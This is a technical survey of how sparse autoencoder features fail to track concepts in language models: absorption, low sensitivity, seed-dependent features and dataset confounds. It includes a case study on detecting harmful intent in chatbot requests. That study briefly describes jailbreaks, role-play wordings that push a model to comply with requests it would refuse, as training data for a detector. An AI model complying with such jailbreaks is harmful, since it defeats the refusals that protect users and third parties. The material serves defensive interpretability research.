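Narrow features with recognisable subjects are easy to notice. It is harder to notice when a general feature appears to work but fails to fire on particular examples because a more specific feature has taken over its role. This is called feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studied it using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always clear.

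They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts that ask for the first letter of a single-token word, and recorded the model's internal state at that token. For each letter, they trained a linear classifier on these states and looked for the SAE feature closest to the classifier's direction.

In one layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 features, feature 6510 is the one for the letter S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of S words it catches, is 0.81. If all its activations were correct, it would catch 0.81/(2 − 0.81) = 68% of the S words, so it misses at most about a third. It misses "short", for example, although the classifier still detects the S and the model can still spell the word.

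On "short", the feature that fires is instead 1085, which responds to various forms of that word. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's direction for S, about a fifth of the value for feature 6510. But it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstructed state.

Chanin and colleagues checked that the model uses the S component of feature 1085's direction. Setting the feature to zero greatly reduced how strongly the model favored the right letter, but had no significant effect if they removed the S component first. So a feature can fail to fire while the concept is still in the model's internal state. In this case, the SAE had assigned the information to another feature.

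Absorption follows from the penalty on activation. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for whatever else is particular to "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The state is p for other S words and p + q for "short". Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with two features, in which δ sets the degree of absorption from 0 to 1:

encoder: w₁ = p − δq, w₂ = q

decoder: d₁ = p, d₂ = q + δp

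On "short", the S feature fires at 1 − δ and the "short" feature at 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (q + δp) = p + q

which is exact for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so the penalty is smallest at δ = 1, where the S feature doesn't fire on "short" at all. In a simulation, they had p occur in 25% of inputs and q in 5%, always together with p. At those rates, full absorption lowers the average activation of the two features from 0.30 to 0.25. (The proof lets d₂ grow longer as δ rises. Many SAEs fix its length at 1, and the "short" feature then has to fire at 1.41, which is still less than 2.)

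Absorption can happen even when the specific case sometimes occurs without the general one. In another simulation, q occurred without p 5% of the time, and the general feature fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. When the strength of p varied a little, the general feature fired at only 0.22 on typical inputs with both, and not at all when p was weak. Partial absorption like this lowers an average without producing any zeros that would draw attention to it.

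Chanin and colleagues counted a case as absorption only if the classifier recognised the letter, none of the letter's main features fired, and one other feature, partly aligned with the classifier, had by far the largest effect on the answer. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They plotted the rates by layer and sparsity and gave no overall figure. Larger SAEs and those with fewer active features per token had higher rates. The count is probably too low because it leaves out partial absorption and cases where several features together replace the main ones.

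Similarly, a general apology feature might not fire on a company's apology for a delayed train if the SAE has a feature for exactly that kind of announcement. Adding more of these announcements to the concept set would then lower the general feature's average further.

### How reliably features fire on similar texts

Absorption is one reason for low sensitivity, but there may be others. Tian and colleagues measured sensitivity without assuming a cause. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages that activate it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the ten new passages that activate it. They did not show GPT-4.1-mini any automatic labels. In early trials, labels had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

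Tian and colleagues applied this method to an SAE with about 1 million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, including 23 (2%) that fired on at most a fifth. They describe this as many interpretable features having poor sensitivity, but the other 94% fired on more than half of the texts.

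The failures seem genuine. Human judges who didn't know each text's source rated 79% of the new texts that failed as indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, and gave the same rating to 83% of the real examples themselves. They found only one of the 62 failed texts unrelated.

Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million, so the miss rate roughly doubled. The decline also appeared in all seven SAE designs compared at smaller sizes. SAEs with more active features per token did slightly better. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features in SAEs that take an average over a whole text as input, so the effect may depend on the design.

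These averages describe features that are common and need little context. Tian and colleagues left out any feature for which they couldn't find 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and any that often stopped firing when they shortened its examples. This excluded 51% of the features in the SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with 1 million. The excluded features could well include those for an unusual concept.

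A sensitivity of 0.86 lowers a feature's average activation by about 14%, whereas splitting a concept evenly across five features lowers each one's average by 80%. Sensitivity also can't detect splitting, because it is measured only on texts like the feature's own examples. A feature for espresso that fires on every text about espresso has perfect sensitivity but may still miss four-fifths of the sentences about coffee.

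### Adding related features together

If several features share a concept, you can add their activations and score the sum. In the coffee example, the sum is 5 on every sentence, well ahead of food and drink. Chanin and colleagues found a real case in layer 0 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on those with a capital "L". A classifier detected the letter L considerably better with two features than with one, but a second feature made little difference for N.

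Deciding which features to add is difficult. Grouping them by label is unreliable because the coffee group would include the "cup of poison" feature and, across layers, the coffin feature too.

Another option is to group features with similar decoder directions, meaning that they push the model's internal state the same way. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the term feature sharding for pairs with nearly the same direction that fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the small model Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose", though their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74. In one sample, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either direction to the internal state had almost the same effect on the model's output. Across the SAEs that Zhang and Wang examined, an average of 21.5% of pairs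 with closely aligned directions fired at largely separate positions.

Such pairs are good candidates for summing, but this method misses absorption. The "short" feature's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction for S, so any reasonable cut-off would exclude it.

The most direct test is whether a feature improves detection. Chanin and colleagues counted a letter as split when one more feature raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. A researcher can use the same rule to decide when to stop adding features. Some concepts need many features, and classifiers for harmful requests may combine about 20.

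Each addition brings its own errors. If every narrow feature fires on 2% of unrelated sentences, independently of the others, at least one of five fires on

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

of them, and at least one of eleven on 20%. A single badly chosen feature can do more damage. Suppose that one of the five coffee features also fires at 5 whenever someone drinks anything, and that four of ten comparison sentences describe this. The sum then averages 5.0 on the coffee sentences and 2.0 on the comparison set, a difference of 3.0. Without that feature, the difference is 4.0, but the group misses two of the ten coffee sentences. Which is better depends on whether a missed sentence or a false alarm does more harm.

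A group of features can also fit the sentences by accident. If each of 32,768 features fired on a random 1% of sentences, about 2,800 of them would fire on at least one of ten coffee sentences and on none of ten comparison sentences. It would be easy to choose a few that together fire on all ten coffee sentences, even if none had anything to do with coffee. Testing on held-out sentences therefore matters even more for a group than for a single feature.

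One can avoid choosing a group by including every feature, weighted by how far its direction agrees with a direction v for the concept:

Σᵢ fᵢ(x, t)(dᵢ · v) = v · (ĥ(x, t) − c)

For the letter S, this gives features 6510 and 1085 about equal influence on the words where each one fires, which repairs the absorption. But the right-hand side is the reconstructed state measured along v. Apart from the SAE's reconstruction error and a constant, a classifier or a difference-in-means vector measures the same thing without an SAE. The advantage of inspecting features separately is then lost. A small group of features keeps some of that advantage, but less as the group grows.

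### A second SAE finds different features

The features available for a group also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order. The SAEs in each pair differed only in their seed, the number that determines their random starting weights. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of their features.

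Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosines were at least 0.7. This definition is strict, so some of the remaining 70% may have had a looser counterpart. Allowing several features to have the same partner made almost no difference.

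Training more SAEs helped only slowly. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, each with about 32,000 features, around 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. These features were less interpretable on average, but some were very clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the most similar feature in another SAE was unrelated. Evidently, a concept can have its own feature in one SAE but not in another.

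The disagreement was greater in larger SAEs and in those that keep only the k largest activations. SAEs trained with a penalty on activation were more consistent. Earlier studies of small SAEs for GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common.

If a search returns five coffee features, it is worth repeating the search with an SAE trained from another seed and comparing the sentences on which the top features fire. The second SAE may have a different number of coffee features, or divide the sentences among them differently, even if the group as a whole covers the same sentences. The Gemma Scope SAEs are not suitable for this check on their own. Paulo and Belrose report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same seed.

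## Harmful intent: how the choice of dataset decides what is found

Even with a fixed SAE, the result of a search depends on the sentences it compares. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported an example of this from their attempt to detect harmful intent in requests to a chatbot. They expected a few well-chosen features to handle unfamiliar requests better than a conventional classifier. The features did worse, but they exposed flaws in the team's data.

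The harmful requests came from the HarmBench benchmark and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. The team added jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to make a model comply with something it would normally refuse, for example by asking it to play a character. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. Other requests gave the model a harmless task involving harmful text, such as counting its words. These should activate a feature for dangerous subjects but not one for harmful intent.

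This gave 4,046 requests for training and 1,014 for validation. The main test used another 3,850 requests that differed systematically from the training data. They came from other collections, one of which contained only harmless requests that sound toxic, and they included jailbreaks and harmless tasks that the training set lacked.

### One feature, twenty features and a linear classifier

Smith and colleagues used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and mostly took each feature's maximum activation over the request. They chose features either by the mean difference in activation between harmful and harmless requests or with a regression that sets most weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results.

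The baseline was a linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of the internal state. It separated the training and validation requests perfectly and had an AUROC of about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. With the original Gemma Scope SAE, the best single feature couldn't separate even the training requests. Smith and colleagues say in their summary that combining about 20 features was enough to fit the training set, though in their detailed results five features already closed most of the gap. These small groups still did distinctly worse than the linear classifier on unfamiliar requests.

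Part of the loss occurs before anyone selects a feature. The team also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction, which includes every feature's contribution. Its score was only 0.0018 lower than with the original states on familiar kinds of request, but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. If these are differences in AUROC, the classifier ranked about one in 20 pairs of unfamiliar requests in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 with the original states.

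The team suspected that the SAE had been trained on too little conversation. Its training data was ordinary text formatted as user prompts, without replies from the model. They trained new SAEs on chat data and continued training the existing ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally. The best single feature came close to the linear classifier in some cases, but overall the retraining closed only about half the gap.

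Other concepts show similar results. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used SAE features at the last token beat conventional ones on only 2.2% of the datasets. In a sample of 60 datasets, maximum pooling across tokens raised this to 19.6%, but the figure fell to 8.7% when the conventional classifier could also use all the tokens.

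They also examined why features perform poorly on altered texts. For three tasks, they had a language model rank eight selected features by relevance. For two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on altered texts, by 0.024 and 0.052, so irrelevant features did some harm. But the total drop in AUROC was much larger, and relevant features failed too. One feature for "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't fire on the French phrase.

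### Question marks and brackets

In an early version of the harmful-intent study, one of the best features for separating the two collections seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the data and found that Alpaca included questions, while the harmful requests were all instructions. The formatting also differed, for example in whether prompts ended in brackets. The team made the formatting uniform before running the experiments described above, but doesn't list the individual changes.

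A simple calculation shows how such a feature can win. Suppose that a share q of the harmless requests contains a question mark and none of the harmful ones does. If one treats the absence of a question mark as a sign of harm, the AUROC is

0.5 + q/2

A real harmful-intent feature that fires on a share s of the harmful requests, and on no harmless ones, has an AUROC of 0.5 + s/2. The question-mark feature therefore has a higher AUROC whenever q is greater than s. With q = 0.4, it scores higher than any such harmful-intent feature that fires on less than 40% of the harmful requests. Yet the question-mark feature would classify "How do I poison my neighbour?" as harmless.

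The search worked as designed. It ranks features by how much they differ between two sets, and these two sets differed in their question marks. Anyone who assumed the top feature represented harmful intent would have been misled, but reading the texts on which it fires revealed that it responds to question marks. Testing it on other requests from the same two collections would not have revealed this, because those requests differ in question marks too.

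A linear classifier trained on the original data would presumably have relied on the same difference, but this would have been hard to notice among its thousands of weights. Cleaning the data therefore helped the baseline too, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this puts the SAE at a slight disadvantage in the comparison.

One can also find such flaws without an SAE. One of the datasets Kantamneni and colleagues studied was for telling human writing from ChatGPT text. An SAE feature that mostly fires on full stops and other punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. The researchers then ran an ordinary linear classifier, trained on the same task, over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

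The sign of the difference affects where such features rank. A question-mark feature fires on the harmless set, so subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one puts it at the bottom of the ranking. Kantamneni and colleagues rank by the absolute difference, which puts it near the top. If the ranking uses the signed difference, both ends of the list are worth reading.

### Sentences from a single source

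HarmBench happened to contain no questions. A concept set written by a language model has its own peculiarities, and Jiang and colleagues measured some of them by comparing different models' answers to the same prompts. Grok-4 invited interaction 46 percentage points more often than nine other models. If Grok-4 wrote a set of apologies and people wrote the comparison sentences, a feature for inviting a reply could rank high among the features found for apology.

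Using the same model for both sets doesn't guarantee the same style, because style also depends on the instruction. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated, the share of its answers to programming problems that gave formal definitions in an academic tone rose by 18 percentage points.

Length has an effect even when the style is identical. Suppose that an irrelevant feature fires on a random 1% of tokens. The probability that it fires at least once in a text of T tokens is

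1 − 0.99ᵀ

This is 11% for 12 tokens and 33% for 40. If the concept sentences are the longer ones, the feature's firing frequency is 22 percentage points higher on them, even though it isn't responding to anything in them. Topic has a similar effect. A model asked for apologies may write mostly about late replies to emails, so features for email rise along with those for apology.

The best precaution is to have several people or models write sentences for both sets, using instructions that differ only in the concept, and to match the sentence lengths.

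### What the comparison set leaves in

Changing only the comparison set can change which feature ranks first. Suppose all the concept sentences are harmful requests phrased as instructions. One feature fires at 4 on any instruction, another at 3 on any dangerous subject, and a third at 2 on harmful intent. The table gives each feature's mean difference for three comparison sets, with the largest for each set in bold.

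| Comparison set | Instruction | Dangerous subject | Harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopaedia sentences about plants | **4** | 3 | 2 |
| Instructions for cooking | 0 | **3** | 2 |
| Instructions for storing poisons safely | 0 | 0 | **2** |

Every row uses the same model, SAE and harmful requests, but only the last comparison set returns the intended feature. Smith and colleagues used similar examples, asking the model to count the words in a harmful text.

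A close comparison set must not contain examples of the concept. If half of the poison-storage instructions were disguised requests for help poisoning someone, the feature for harmful intent would score only 1.

### What the SAE saw in training

A search can only return features that the SAE has learned, and these depend on its training data. Suppose that a concept's direction has strength a in the internal state on a fraction p of the training tokens, and that no other feature covers it. With the usual penalty λ on activation, a dedicated feature fires at a − λ/2 and lowers the average training loss by

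p(a − λ/2)²

The gain is proportional to how often the concept occurs. If jailbreaks appear on one token in 1,000 in chat data but one in a million in web text, the gain from a feature for them is 1,000 times larger for an SAE trained on chat than for one trained on web text. The formula doesn't depend on whether the model uses the direction to produce its answer, so a feature may exist because something was common in the SAE's training text, even though the model doesn't use it.

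One reply is that a language model learns from similar text, so it is likely to represent what is common there. If a rare concept has no SAE feature, the model may still represent it. It would be a worse error if an SAE feature reflected a regularity of the text that plays no part in the model's reasoning, and frequency alone can't rule this out. Changing the feature's activation and observing the model's output is a more direct test.

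The chat experiments partly support the concern. Training on conversations improved the best single feature for harmful intent, but adding the prompts used to train the study's classifiers made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues caution that their results may be too noisy to show small effects.

The publisher of an SAE can also limit what a search finds. Jiang and colleagues had descriptions for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in their SAE. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire, the company that released the SAE, removed many harmful features.

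### Chance winners among 16,384 features

Even a dataset without such a flaw can produce a convincing feature by chance if it is small. In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) looked for features of contradiction and paradox in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using 85 prompts from 17 cases, such as the barber who shaves all and only the villagers who don't shave themselves. Each case had an original statement, three rewordings and a similar statement that makes sense. Lee labelled the prompts as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting themselves).

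The SAE had 16,384 features. For each label, Lee selected the two features whose average (logarithmic) activation stood out most from the other labels, then displayed their activations on the same 85 prompts. Feature 753 looks very specific, since it fired on 9% of the paradoxes and on nothing else. But 9% of 32 paradoxes is only three prompts. A feature that fires on three of the 85 prompts at random has a probability of

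(32/85) × (31/84) × (30/83) ≈ 5%

of hitting only paradoxes. One such feature in 20 would therefore look equally specific.

The prompts are also not independent. If the three prompts were rewordings of one case, the feature might respond to something specific to that case. Eight of the 17 cases are paradoxes, so a feature that fires only on the unusual statements of one randomly chosen case has a 47% chance of looking specific to paradox.

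For features that fire more often, one can estimate how large a difference luck produces. Suppose that M features have no connection with the concept, and that each one's mean difference, divided by its standard error, follows a bell curve. About one of them will exceed the value z at which

M(1 − Φ(z)) = 1

where Φ is again the normal cumulative probability. For M = 16,384, z is 3.84. With n sentences in each set, this corresponds to a Cohen's d of z√(2/n).

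| Sentences in each set | d exceeded by about one of 16,384 | d exceeded by about one of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

With ten sentences in each set, the best meaningless feature can easily pass 0.8, the value above which Ma and colleagues counted a response to inserted words as strong. The column for 900 features is closer to Lee's situation, because only features that fired on at least one of the 85 prompts could be selected. An average of 10.9 features were active per prompt, so at most about 927 different features can have fired. The table is only a rough guide, since features that fire rarely don't follow a bell curve.

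Selection inflates the top feature's score because it favours features whose random error happens to be positive. The errors on new sentences are independent of that selection, so a meaningless feature's expected difference on them is zero. Retesting only the selected features also greatly reduces the number of tests. If all 16,384 features were meaningless, about 819 would pass at the usual 5% level. If only ten meaningless candidates were tested on new sentences, an average of 0.5 would pass.

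The new sentences must come from new cases. If rewordings of the barber paradox are in both halves of the data, a feature for that paradox can pass the test. Lee kept all five versions of each case together when testing a linear classifier. On unseen cases, the classifier distinguished coherent statements from others with up to 79% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, where guessing gives 50%. Lee did not test the SAE features this way and describes them only as candidates for further study.

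Some of the candidates also had activations that correlated strongly with the length (norm) of the internal state. The absolute r was as high as 0.91, so length could account for up to 83% of their variance. Apart from the effect of the offset, lengthening a state without changing its direction raises the activation of every feature that already points partly in that direction. If the contradictions produced longer states, many features would therefore look like contradiction features, and adding more prompts of the same kind would only make the difference look more reliable. Comparing prompts whose states are about equally long would show whether the features still differ.

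### One neuron, several meanings

Testing on held-out sentences from the same source guards against chance results but not against the source's peculiarities. Before SAEs were in common use, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* how misleading a single source can be. They looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in BERT, an earlier language model from Google.

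Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described events on particular dates. In novels, the top sentences described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each pattern was clear, but knowing one would not have helped a researcher predict the others.

Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets. Two annotators agreed that they saw a pattern in 80% of the groups of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn groups. But they also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the groups for random directions in BERT's internal state, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a direction had a special role in the model.

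Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along any direction come from a different region in each. Similar sentences lie close together, so the top ten resemble one another. People are also quick to see patterns. The researchers did find some directions with a stable meaning, and they recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

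SAE features are usually easier to interpret than neurons, so the figure of 2.5 may not apply to them. Automatic labels still carry the risk because they are usually based on texts from one collection. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, list this reliance on one collection among the weaknesses of such labels. One of their alternatives needs no collection of texts because it describes a feature by the tokens its direction makes more likely in the model's output.

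### Looking for a concept or discovering one

The researchers in the harmful-intent study found question marks without setting out to look for them. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for this kind of discovery. They distinguish tasks that start from a known concept, such as detecting harmful intent, from tasks whose answer is a concept, such as finding out what makes people click on a headline.

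Their main reason is that an SAE provides a list of concepts varied enough to be likely to contain the answer and short enough to search. The concepts are also fairly precise, so a feature for rabbits, say, doesn't fire on all animals. Researchers can also check a discovery without relying on the feature. If a feature suggests that surprising headlines attract more clicks, they can mark the headlines as surprising or not and count the clicks. A feature that misses a third of the surprising headlines can still lead to the right idea, but it would make a poor detector. By this standard, SAEs are less well suited to searching for a feature with paraphrases, while reading the resulting list to see how the two sets differ is one of their strengths.

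Other researchers doubt that even discovery requires an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues' punctuation example shows that a linear classifier can also reveal a flaw in a dataset. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that their SAE revealed larger differences between models' answers than language models did when asked to compare the answers directly, and it used between an eighth and half as many tokens. Peng and colleagues acknowledge the view that the most important problems start from known concepts, in which case success at discovery would be little reason to invest in SAEs.

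Smith and colleagues made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, partly because of their results on harmful intent. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputes what those results show. He thinks even a perfect SAE might not produce classifiers that cope better with unfamiliar texts, because the idea that relying on few concepts makes a classifier more robust is a separate assumption. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study, replied that people care about the concept of harmful intent, and that the size of the gap suggests the SAE failed to find the right concepts.

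Marks also thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability. He sees more value in removing a known flaw when there is no data to separate it from the concept. In an earlier project, he and his colleagues had a classifier that was supposed to identify people's professions from their biographies but relied on gender. They removed the gender-related features by hand, without any examples labelled by gender. In the harmful-intent study, this would have meant deleting the question-mark feature instead of collecting harmful questions.

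Marks concedes that deleting gendered words also worked well on the biographies, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubts that the situation would arise often, because researchers who have the resources to study a model's features can usually collect better data.

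## Averaging before the features are computed: features for whole passages

Better comparison sentences change which features a search picks, but they can't add a feature that the SAE lacks. Most SAEs learn from single tokens, and many of their features describe single tokens. In 2026, several groups instead trained SAEs on the average internal state of a whole passage. Such an SAE gives one set of features per passage, and more of these features seem to concern the passage's subject or style. It can still pick up repeated words, though, and much of the evidence for it comes from language-model judges.

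### Four tokens about one topic

The usual search computes feature activations at each token and then averages them. One can instead average the internal states and compute the features once from the result. The two orders give different answers because the encoder sets weak signals to zero. In the usual order, if a signal is weak at every token, the encoder discards it before the averaging starts.

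In a simple example, a passage has four different words, each one token long. Each token carries a signal for its own word at strength 2.0 and a signal for the topic they all share at strength 0.9. The four word signals and the topic signal point in independent directions, and the encoder keeps only the strongest signal it receives.

| | Each of the four words | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Encode each token, then average | 0.5 | 0 |
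| Average internal state, before encoding | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Average the states, then encode | 0 | 0.9 |

When the encoder runs on each token separately, it keeps the word and discards the topic every time. Averaging the four tokens' states first shrinks each word to 2.0/4 = 0.5, because only one token carries it. The topic stays at 0.9 because all four tokens carry it, so the encoder keeps the topic.

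More generally, if a word has strength w and occurs on m of T tokens, its strength in the average is wm/T. A topic with strength s on every token is stronger as long as

m/T < s/w

In the example, s/w is 0.45. A word that takes up two of the four tokens would average 1.0 and displace the topic. Averaging favours whatever recurs throughout the passage, whether a subject, a refrain or the vertical bars in a table. Real SAEs also keep many signals, often more than 100, so a word that appears much less often can still be kept.

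The topic gains here because the signals compete for a single place. With a standard encoder, where each feature only has to exceed its own threshold, averaging first would not help:

max(0, wᵢ · h̄ + bᵢ) ≤ average over t of max(0, wᵢ · h(x, t) + bᵢ)

With the same SAE weights, a feature's activation on the average state h̄ is never higher than its average activation over the tokens. If the topic feature is below its threshold at all four tokens, it is also below it on h̄. Averaging first helps only with an SAE trained on averages, which can learn lower thresholds because the signals from individual words are weaker in averaged states.

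In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) measured how badly each kind of SAE reconstructs the other's input. The table shows the squared reconstruction error as a share of the squared length of the input.

| SAE trained on | Error on single tokens | Error on averages |
|---|---|---|
| Single tokens | 0.162 | 0.355 |
| Averages | 1.799 | 0.097 |

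An error of 1.799 is worse than the error of 1 from returning a vector of zeros. The 0.355 also fits the suspicion that Karne's erratic results with mean pooling came from feeding averaged states to an SAE for single tokens. Public collections such as Gemma Scope are therefore a poor basis for this kind of search, and researchers have to train a new SAE. Training at this scale doesn't take much compute. Der and colleagues made one pass through about 1.6 million averages in roughly an hour and a half on four H100 processors.

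### Topic features that switch on and off

Interpretability researchers have noticed that features labeled with broad topics fire at seemingly random places within a text. The texts that activate such a feature most may all be about AI agency, for example, but the label describes only each text as a whole and doesn't explain where in it the feature fires.

The four-token example suggests a reason. A topic applies to every token in the passage, but each activation of its feature counts against the SAE's sparsity constraint. Whether the SAE activates the feature at a given token therefore depends on what else the state contains. If one of the words had a signal of only 0.8, the topic feature would activate at that token and nowhere else. Der and colleagues also report that features for concepts commonly fire at scattered positions.

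If this explanation is right, some of the topic's signal should be present in the internal states but missing from the SAE's output. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for such a signal in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They first measured how far the internal state still pointed in a feature's direction some tokens after the feature had fired. The alignment faded more slowly in ordinary documents than in a control that strung together sentences from different documents, but that could mean only that the feature had fired again. They then added a weighted copy of earlier activations to the SAE's reconstruction of later states. This reduced the error on ordinary documents but not when the earlier activations came from the shuffled control, so the SAE had left out something that the preceding text could supply.

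*Priors in Time* (2025) traces the problem to an assumption built into SAEs, that the concepts at one position are independent of those at earlier positions. But a text that is about coffee at one token is very likely to be about coffee at the next.

Averaging after encoding keeps part of the signal from a feature that fires on only some tokens. If a topic feature fires at 0.9 on ten of 100 tokens, its mean is 0.09, which is low but enough for the feature to rank if nothing else distinguishes the two sets. *Latent Terms* (2026), a study of document search, encodes each token separately and adds up the activations. Taking the maximum instead gave slightly but consistently worse results, which the paper attributes to the loss of repeated weak activations. Encoding before averaging therefore weakens the signal for a topic whose feature fires on only some tokens, and misses the topic completely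 only if the feature fires on none.

### Reconstructing a passage or predicting its neighbour

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang and colleagues separate the effect of averaging from the effect of what the SAE has to predict. They cut documents into pairs of neighbouring passages, A and B, with average states μ_A and μ_B, and trained three SAEs:

- Mean-Chunk receives μ_A and reconstructs μ_A.
- Cross-Chunk receives μ_A and predicts μ_B, and the reverse.
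- Joint-Chunk does both, using all of its features for the reconstruction and half of them for the prediction.

Learning a word that fills the passage helps Mean-Chunk, because the word is part of what it must reconstruct. It helps Cross-Chunk only if the word also helps to predict the next passage. If the four-token passage comes before another on the same topic with four new words, only the topic helps with that prediction. But the name of a character who appears throughout a novel would help with both reconstruction and prediction.

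For comparison, they trained two token-level SAEs. One, BatchTopK, keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs. The other, Temporal, also trains a fifth of its features to have similar activations on neighbouring tokens. All five SAEs were trained on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base with the same billion tokens of the Pile, and each had 65,536 features, with about 128 active per input. The passages were 32 to 512 tokens long.

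The setup can't match the five SAEs in every respect, because an input is one token for two of them and one passage for the other three. The token-level SAEs therefore had a billion training examples, and the passage-level ones had about five million. The token-level SAEs could also use 128 features at every token of a passage, while the passage-level ones could use 128 for the whole passage.

A feature could also respond to a passage's length. Each passage goes through the model separately, and the average includes every token except padding, so it always includes the passage's first token. If that token has massive activations of the same size in every passage, they contribute 16 times as much to the average for a 32-token passage as for a 512-token one.

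To see what kinds of features each SAE had learned, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 at random from each. For every feature, they gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Flash ten strongly activating texts, each from a different document, without saying which SAE the feature came from. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of the ten texts shared a concept or function and no rule about wording or formatting was enough to explain the pattern.

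Only 34.8% of Mean-Chunk's features passed, but that was about twice BatchTopK's 17.2%. Sampling error is about three percentage points for Mean-Chunk and just over two for BatchTopK, so chance can't explain the difference. Temporal did no better than BatchTopK.

The test may also favour passage-level SAEs. The judge saw no activation values, so it probably couldn't tell which word in a text had activated a token-level feature. If a feature responded to a sarcastic remark in the middle of a news report, the judge might have found no pattern.

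Averaging alone didn't improve every result. Wang and colleagues represented 2,048 scientific papers from eight fields by their features and checked how many of each paper's neighbours came from the same field. The share was 66.6% for Mean-Chunk, 66.7% for BatchTopK, 67.8% for Temporal and 70.6% for Cross-Chunk. The gain here came from predicting the neighbouring passage, though the token-level SAEs did better than Cross-Chunk for economics and mathematics.

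Cross-Chunk also led in a retrieval test, which was to find the other passage from the same document among 749 candidates. The two passages shared at most 10% of their distinct words. The right one was in the top five for 77.0% of queries with Cross-Chunk and 64.1% with Temporal. This is impressive for passages with so few words in common, but the test suits Cross-Chunk unusually well because its training task was to predict the other passage in just such a pair.

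### Backtracking with and without the cue words

The test most relevant to a paraphrase search covers five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking, and follows up Ma and colleagues' study of reasoning features. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote 500 passages for each kind. Wang and colleagues used 400 to choose one feature per SAE and kept the other 100 for testing. They set each feature's cut-off so that the feature fired on at most 5% of a set of ordinary Pile documents.

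DeepSeek then rewrote every test passage in two ways, one that kept the reasoning but removed cue words such as "wait", and one that kept the cue words but removed the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk SAE detected 66% of the backtracking without cue words, while both token-level SAEs detected less than 5%. With 100 passages, the 95% interval for the 66% is about 56% to 75%.

A detector that fires on everything would reach 100% on this measure, so the false alarms on cue words alone matter just as much. Wang and colleagues show these rates only in a chart and describe Mean-Chunk as rejecting such passages. For some of the SAEs, one can work out more from a combined score they report. It is the average of R, the share of cue-free reasoning that the feature detects, and 1 − F, where F is its rate of false alarms on the cue-only passages. If G is the combined score,

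R − F = 2G − 1

A feature that never fires and one that always fires both have a G of 50%. Averaged over the five kinds of reasoning, the results are:

| SAE | Combined score G | R − F, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 46.6% | −6.8 |
| Temporal | 25.9% | −48.2 |
| Joint-Chunk, three settings | 59.2–64.0% | +18.4 to +28.0 |

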